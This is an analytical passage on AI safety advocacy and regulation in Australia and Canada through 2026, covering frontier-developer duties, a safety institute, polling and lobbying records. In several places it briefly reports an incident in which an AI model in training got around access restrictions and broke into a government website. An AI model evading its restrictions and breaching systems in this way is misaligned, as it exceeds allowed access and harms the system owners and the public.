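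Arora wanted every deployed agent to have written limits stating what it may do by itself, what needs a human's approval and what it must never do. The agent would have to stop and report back whenever it was denied access. Before releasing a particularly powerful agent, a company would also have to show why the task needed so much autonomy. He compared this to privacy law, which requires an assessment before deployment, and to safety engineering, where a company must present evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

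This would give a regulator something specific to check. But writing down a boundary doesn't ensure that an agent will stay within it, and the Medicare breach involved a model that got around existing restrictions. The model was also still in training, so a rule that covered only deployed agents would not yet have applied. The boundaries would need to cover training as well.

His colleague Geoff Webb wanted the law to make clear that the people who create and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. He thought developers would take enough care only if they knew they would be held accountable. The government has so far agreed only to look at criminal law reform. A victim seeking compensation would still have to rely on existing law and might struggle to show which of several companies was at fault.

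Australians had become more suspicious of AI companies by the time supporters and critics were debating the plan. The Straits Times describes a growing backlash against the companies' ethics, their use of creative work and the environmental impact of their data centres. Albanese said that "social licence", meaning public acceptance, was "absolutely critical". He therefore had reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk to look tough on AI companies.

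### The committee's final report

The joint committee published its final report by 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, members supported an AI safety regulator and noted that Albanese had announced such a regulator two weeks earlier. The recommendation therefore added little pressure. It did come from a committee with a Liberal deputy chair, two years after the Coalition's senators had called an AI act a last resort, but it doesn't commit the Coalition to voting for the bill.

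The committee also wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. This might be more useful to advocates than another inquiry. The government took 16 months to answer the Senate's 2024 report, and by then some of the report's evidence was badly out of date. A permanent committee could call ministers and company executives back whenever something went wrong, and would let members build the knowledge that Walsh had found lacking.

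Much of the report was about expanding AI in Australia. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that members supported building more data centres and training frontier models in Australia, with some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. They also wanted national standards for the effects on energy and water, and conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country. Other recommendations covered payment for artists, consultation with workers before employers introduce AI, and help for small businesses.

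According to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several technology executives called the report a solid start, provided the government acted on it. An executive at the payroll company ADP used the report's release to present a survey in which 44% of Australian workers used AI several times a week but only 13% expected it to improve their job responsibilities over the next year. He took this as a reason for employers to build trust. The survey is also another sign that people will use AI a great deal without expecting much good from it. The promise of faster adoption is therefore a shaky argument for the new duties, and the Medicare breach is a better one.

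## Whether advocacy changed what governments did

By December 2026, Australia had an AI safety institute and a plan for binding duties on frontier developers, both of which advocates had asked for. Canada had let its AI bill die and hadn't backed a ban on superintelligence. Counting these as two wins and two losses for the advocates could be misleading, because governments sometimes do what a group wants for reasons of their own.

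Four kinds of evidence would suggest that advocates made a difference:

1. They made the request before the government decided.
2. The official text contains wording or ideas that came from them and that few others were using.
3. Officials name them as a reason for the decision.
4. Nothing else would have been enough to produce the decision.

The first is necessary but doesn't prove much, since a group that asks for a dozen things will sometimes ask for one the government would have done anyway. The third can overstate or understate the advocates' influence, because ministers thank people out of politeness, and an official who borrows an idea from a charity may present it as the department's own. The fourth matters most, but it requires a guess about what would have happened without the advocates.

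| Request | Outcome | Asked first? | Distinctive wording adopted? | Did officials credit advocates? | Main rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass AIDA | Died in January 2025 and never returned | Yes | Little sign of it | Not applicable | Prorogation, the privacy dispute, a new prime minister, foreign example, US trade policy |
| An Australian safety institute | Announced in November 2025 and now testing models | Yes, from 2023 | No, similar institutes already existed abroad | Only "civil society" in general | The Seoul Declaration, foreign institutes, business support |
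| Binding duties on frontier developers | Announced in November 2026, with no bill yet | Yes, from 2023 in some form | Some, but other governments used it too | The official review credits an incident | The Medicare breach, EU and Californian law, distrust of AI companies |
| A ban on superintelligence | No ban in either country | Yes | No | No | US opposition, the wish for AI investment |

### Why AIDA stayed dead

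The government's decision not to reintroduce AIDA is a better test of advocacy than the act's failure to pass, because the House of Commons industry committee (INDU) never reached the AI clauses. Prorogation ended both AIDA and the privacy half of Bill C-27, but the government tabled a new privacy bill, C-36, in June 2026 (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026, *Canada Trends and Developments*). It introduced its chatbot bill the same month. So the government had the time and the drafters for digital legislation, and chose not to include a general AI law.

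Some lawyers blame the act itself for its failure. Mondaq's *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* criticises it for exempting government and for treating general-purpose AI as automatically "high-risk", which put Canada out of step with other countries. The claim about high-risk treatment is slightly inaccurate, since Champagne's amendments gave general-purpose systems their own duties. But the concern about being out of step is similar to Evan Solomon's reason for not pursuing comprehensive regulation, that Canada shouldn't do it alone.

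Black, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy*, put part of the blame on a process that favoured industry and lost the public's trust. They argue that technology companies would have gained from either an outdated law or a weak new one. That may explain why rights groups turned against the bill, but not why the government later replaced the privacy half without replacing the AI half.

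US trade policy could explain it, though the evidence is indirect. Black and colleagues point out that Carney withdrew Canada's digital services tax, which Washington had challenged, and got nothing in return. They infer from how the United States has treated the EU and Britain that Canada is "surely facing pressures" to limit its AI rules too. The inference is reasonable, but American pressure isn't enough to stop a government from acting. An American industry group had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's guardrails, and in July 2026 Albanese promised to consult "our trading partners" on the new standards. He still announced binding duties on frontier developers four months later.

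Elections explain more of the change in policy in Canada than in Australia. Carney became prime minister in March 2025, won an election the next month and appointed a minister who wanted lighter rules. In Australia, Labor proposed binding guardrails, won an election, dropped them and then promised binding rules again, all under the same prime minister.

### The best case for the advocates

Advocates can claim more credit for Australia's decision to create its institute than for any other government decision. In the 2023 consultation, Good Ancestors asked for an Australian lab to assess AI systems. Britain had not yet set up the first national AI safety institute. Greg Sadler and his colleagues repeated the request to the Senate, the Treasury and the parties in the 2025 election.

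Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) describes the government as "responding to calls from Australia's AI safety community dating back to 2023". The group was describing its own success. Information Age, which had less reason to credit the group, also wrote that the decision followed "years of advocacy", but attributed that advocacy to industry experts, other bodies and some politicians. The officials it quoted were less specific. Andrew Charlton mentioned working with "industry, business, unions, and civil society", a list that could include almost any group.

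The main rival explanation is that existing commitments may have been enough to make Australia act without the advocates, and Good Ancestors itself pointed to those commitments. In its January 2025 request to the Treasury, the charity argued that Australia had already committed itself by signing the Seoul Declaration. It also cited a recommendation about technical expertise in overseeing automated systems from the royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful welfare debt scheme.

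However, the announcement came 18 months after Seoul, and a government can easily forget a promise with no deadline unless somebody keeps bringing it up.

The timing also supports the explanation that ministers set up the institute as a cheap way to show concern about AI while refusing to legislate. They announced it, at a cost of about A$7.5 million a year, a week before they published the plan that left out the guardrails. Even if that was their motive, advocates had already given the Treasury a costed proposal, which may have influenced what ministers chose to announce.

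### What the polls can and can't explain

Large majorities in both countries want AI regulated, but their size depends on the question. The Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,803 adults in May 2026 (its charts give a base of 1,680). Asked to choose between two statements, 68% of respondents said governments "must heavily regulate AI and tech companies, even if it slows development", while 16% preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves. Even among people who had voted Conservative in 2025, 52% wanted heavy regulation.

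An Australian survey got almost the same number in a different way. For the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), Talbot Mills Research questioned 2,010 adults in January 2026 and offered three options:

- strict rules that limit risk, "even if it slows innovation" (36%)
- a balanced approach, with clear rules that still allow innovation (53%)
- minimal rules, leaving it to the market unless problems arise (5%)

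The pollsters then asked people in the middle group which way they leaned, and the total for strict rules rose to 69%. Canadians had no middle option, though many would probably have chosen one. The Australian sponsor was campaigning for regulation, so the results call for some caution, but wording favourable to regulation seems unlikely to be the only reason that support for minimal rules was just 5%.

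Majority support for AI regulation doesn't explain when governments acted. In August 2025, a Leger poll of 1,518 Canadians found that 85% thought governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported the result alongside Solomon's statement that he would put less emphasis on regulation. In Australia, 64% preferred strict rules to minimal ones in August 2025, four months before the government dropped the guardrails. That share had risen only to 69% by January 2026, six months before Albanese promised mandatory standards.

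The public and the safety advocates also worry about different things. When Talbot Mills asked Australians to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words, 22% mentioned jobs. Misinformation and privacy each got 15%, and loss of control or misaligned AI got 10%, down from 12% five months earlier. When the pollsters read out 17 possible concerns, AI "becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it" came second to last. Still, 68% were at least moderately concerned about it, and the wording may have lowered that figure by leaving out people who fear losing control of AI but don't expect it to become conscious.

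Canadians have similar priorities. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Lavigne, Hayes et al., 2026) reports that 69% want stricter rules on how chatbots interact with young people, and only 6% want looser ones. If voters were driving policy, we would expect laws about chatbots, privacy and jobs. Canada's chatbot bill and the consumer priorities that Australian ministers published in July fit that expectation, but the frontier duties fit it less well.

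Pressure from voters explains the Australian institute least well. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) puts awareness of the institute and the National AI Plan at 9%. Voters are unlikely to have demanded a body so few of them have heard of, so it is more plausible that ministers were listening to specialists.

In the Angus Reid survey, 74% of Canadians said that no government was truly equipped to regulate AI fast enough to keep pace with it. This may explain why popular support for regulation has so little influence on governments. People who want rules but don't expect a government to deliver them may not punish a minister who fails to do so.

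Polls may also have helped advocates by supporting their argument that rules would increase adoption. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a Tech Policy Design Institute survey of more than 2,300 Australians, 70% of whom said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. Albanese also spoke in July of building "confidence and trust in AI". But Ed Husic was already making the adoption argument in January 2024, a year before Good Ancestors put it to the Treasury, so Albanese's speech is weak evidence of the charity's influence.

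### What the lobbying records leave out

Company lobbying is probably the hardest of the other possible causes to measure. Canada's public registry lists who lobbied which department and on what subject, but Black and colleagues found that many entries from large technology companies gave little or no detail about what the company wanted. On a bill about online harms, LinkedIn's consultants listed several broad subjects and gave only "online harms, protection of minors and their data online" as details. Salesforce grouped trade, procurement, law enforcement and access to information together. Black and colleagues also found that most of Google's in-house lobbyists had worked for the Canadian government, so the company presumably knew whom to contact.

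Counting registry entries would show which companies had access but not what they asked for. It would also be a poor way to compare companies with non-profits. On 19 January 2026, Canada narrowed its exemption for organisations whose staff spend limited time lobbying. According to Mondaq's *Surge in federal lobbying registrations projected with lowered registration threshold*, the new threshold will bring in thousands of businesses and non-profits, so part of any rise in registered non-profit lobbying in 2026 will come from the rule change. Unpaid volunteers don't have to register, so much of the work of a group like PauseAI's Canadian chapter would not appear.

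The best available comparison for AIDA is the minister's list of consultations, in which big business far outnumbered academics. Businesses did not all want the same things, though. The IJF, a Canadian non-profit newsroom, found that an association of major music labels had registered to lobby for stronger copyright protection in connection with the AI bill, which AI companies were unlikely to welcome.

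Better records take time to keep, which is hard on small groups. A witness told the House of Commons ethics committee (2026) that the reforms impose a heavy administrative burden on everyone, not just large companies with many lobbying files. AI Governance and Safety Canada has one full-time employee, so each hour spent on disclosure leaves less time for meeting MPs. But without such records, nobody can check claims like ControlAI's count of more than 120 briefings.

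Australia discloses less about lobbying. Its federal register covers lobbyists who work for outside clients, not a company's own staff, and doesn't list individual meetings, so outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI or Google met ministers before a decision, or what they asked for. On the day of his July speech, Albanese said he had "met with a range of the companies" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Television interview*), but he didn't say which ones or how often.

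Public evidence suggests that companies had a good deal of influence in 2025 and less in 2026. Region wrote that the government had "given business what it wants" by pausing the guardrails. But the Productivity Commission had also advised pausing them, so it is hard to say how much difference the lobbying made.

### What research suggests about committees and letters

Research on other legislatures suggests what to expect from a committee hearing or a constituent's letter. Benton and Russell (2013), in *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees*, studied the recommendations that seven British House of Commons committees made between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40% of them, and was more likely to accept recommendations for small changes. By that standard, it was not unusual for the Australian government to decline the Senate committee's recommendation of an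 AI act.

A high acceptance rate can also exaggerate influence, because committees sometimes recommend what a government already plans to do, as Australia's joint committee did with the AI safety regulator.

*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports an unusually good test of phone calls to legislators. Bergan and Cole randomly selected Michigan state legislators to receive calls from constituents in favour of a bill against school bullying. The calls raised a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

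That is a large effect for a few phone calls, but it probably wouldn't carry over to Ottawa or Canberra, because legislators in Michigan have more freedom to vote against their party. Even if constituents persuade an Australian Labor MP, the MP still has to vote as the caucus has decided. The calls can then work only through what the MP says to ministers in private, which wouldn't show up in voting records.

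The Michigan bill also addressed a familiar problem, and legislators had little to lose by voting for it. Persuading an MP to support a ban on a technology that doesn't exist yet is harder. Neither study measured the effect of written submissions to government consultations, which took up much of Australian advocates' early effort.

### Two readings of the November plan

Part of the case that advocates influenced the frontier duties is how quickly the duties appeared. The Australian government commissioned its rapid review of the Medicare breach in September 2026 and announced six duties on 10 November. Two months is too short to design a system of regulation from nothing, so officials must have worked from existing proposals. Good Ancestors and PauseAI Australia had already asked for some of the duties. On this reading, advocates spent years preparing options that few people wanted, and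 ministers took them up when the breach made them useful.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), comes close to acknowledging this. It describes such incidents as "warnings months ago" that had become a reality. It also asks the government to consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour", a term from the research field that advocates draw on. But AI companies use the term too, and the review's opening pages name the OpenAI incident as its trigger and do not say who gave the warnings.

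The other reading is that ministers would have acted anyway. Albanese committed to mandatory AI standards in July, two months before the government learned of the breach. He described the standards as a cabinet decision that followed a lot of consultation. When the interviewer asked whether voters' anxiety was behind the change, he didn't answer directly and talked about shaping AI in Australia's interests. According to The New Daily's *PM outlines standards for AI, data centres in major speech* (2026), the promise came after months of pressure from the technology industry and from advocates worried about rapid economic change. Those advocates seem to be different from the ones worried about extinction.

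In the speech, published by the Australian Government, Albanese said that no government could "press pause" on AI. He named no AI safety group. He mentioned civil aviation as an earlier technology that had needed a coordinated response. This comparison can't be traced to the 2025 election letter from Australians for AI Safety, which also compared AI with aviation, because Husic and the consumer group CHOICE had used aviation as an example in 2024.

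The breach happened next, and White describes the November duties simply as the government's response to it. The Straits Times also mentions growing global unease after a series of hacking incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Officials could also have worked out what to do without a charity's submission, because California and the EU already had laws for frontier developers, and the department's own 2024 guardrails included risk management, testing and disclosure.

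The second reading better explains why the government acted when it did. The July plan contained hardly anything on frontier risk, and the main change between July and November was that an AI model had got into a government website. Canada offers a rough comparison. Its advocates had briefed more than 120 legislators, and its ministers followed the same international argument about extinction in September, but no AI company had reported breaking into a Canadian government system, and the country still had no bill on frontier AI. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but it suggests that an incident at home moves a government more than many briefings do.

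Advocacy may still have shaped the content of the duties. People with concerns similar to the advocates' helped develop the 2024 guardrails, which make the advocates' submissions look unnecessary. The Gradient Institute's chief executive sat on the expert group that advised officials, who partly accepted the institute's 2023 warning about frontier models. Nobody has shown that he persuaded them, but a 2023 submission could plausibly have influenced the law Albanese promised three years later. If so, technical advice from inside the process had more effect than the open letters and petitions.

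Requests with few backers outside the safety movement failed, which is another clue to how much advocacy mattered. Canadian ministers didn't take up Wyatt Tessari L'Allié's proposed moratorium on new AI agents or a ban on superintelligence, and Australian ministers rejected a treaty to pause AI. By contrast, the institute had support from the Business Council of Australia, and the frontier duties resembled laws that large companies already had to follow elsewhere.

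This could mean that advocates succeed only when more powerful groups already agree with them. It could also mean that advocates succeed by persuading those groups, and Good Ancestors spends part of its time building alliances. To tell which is true, a historian would need to see the drafts and briefing notes that ministers used between September and November 2026, but Australia keeps its cabinet records closed for 20 years.
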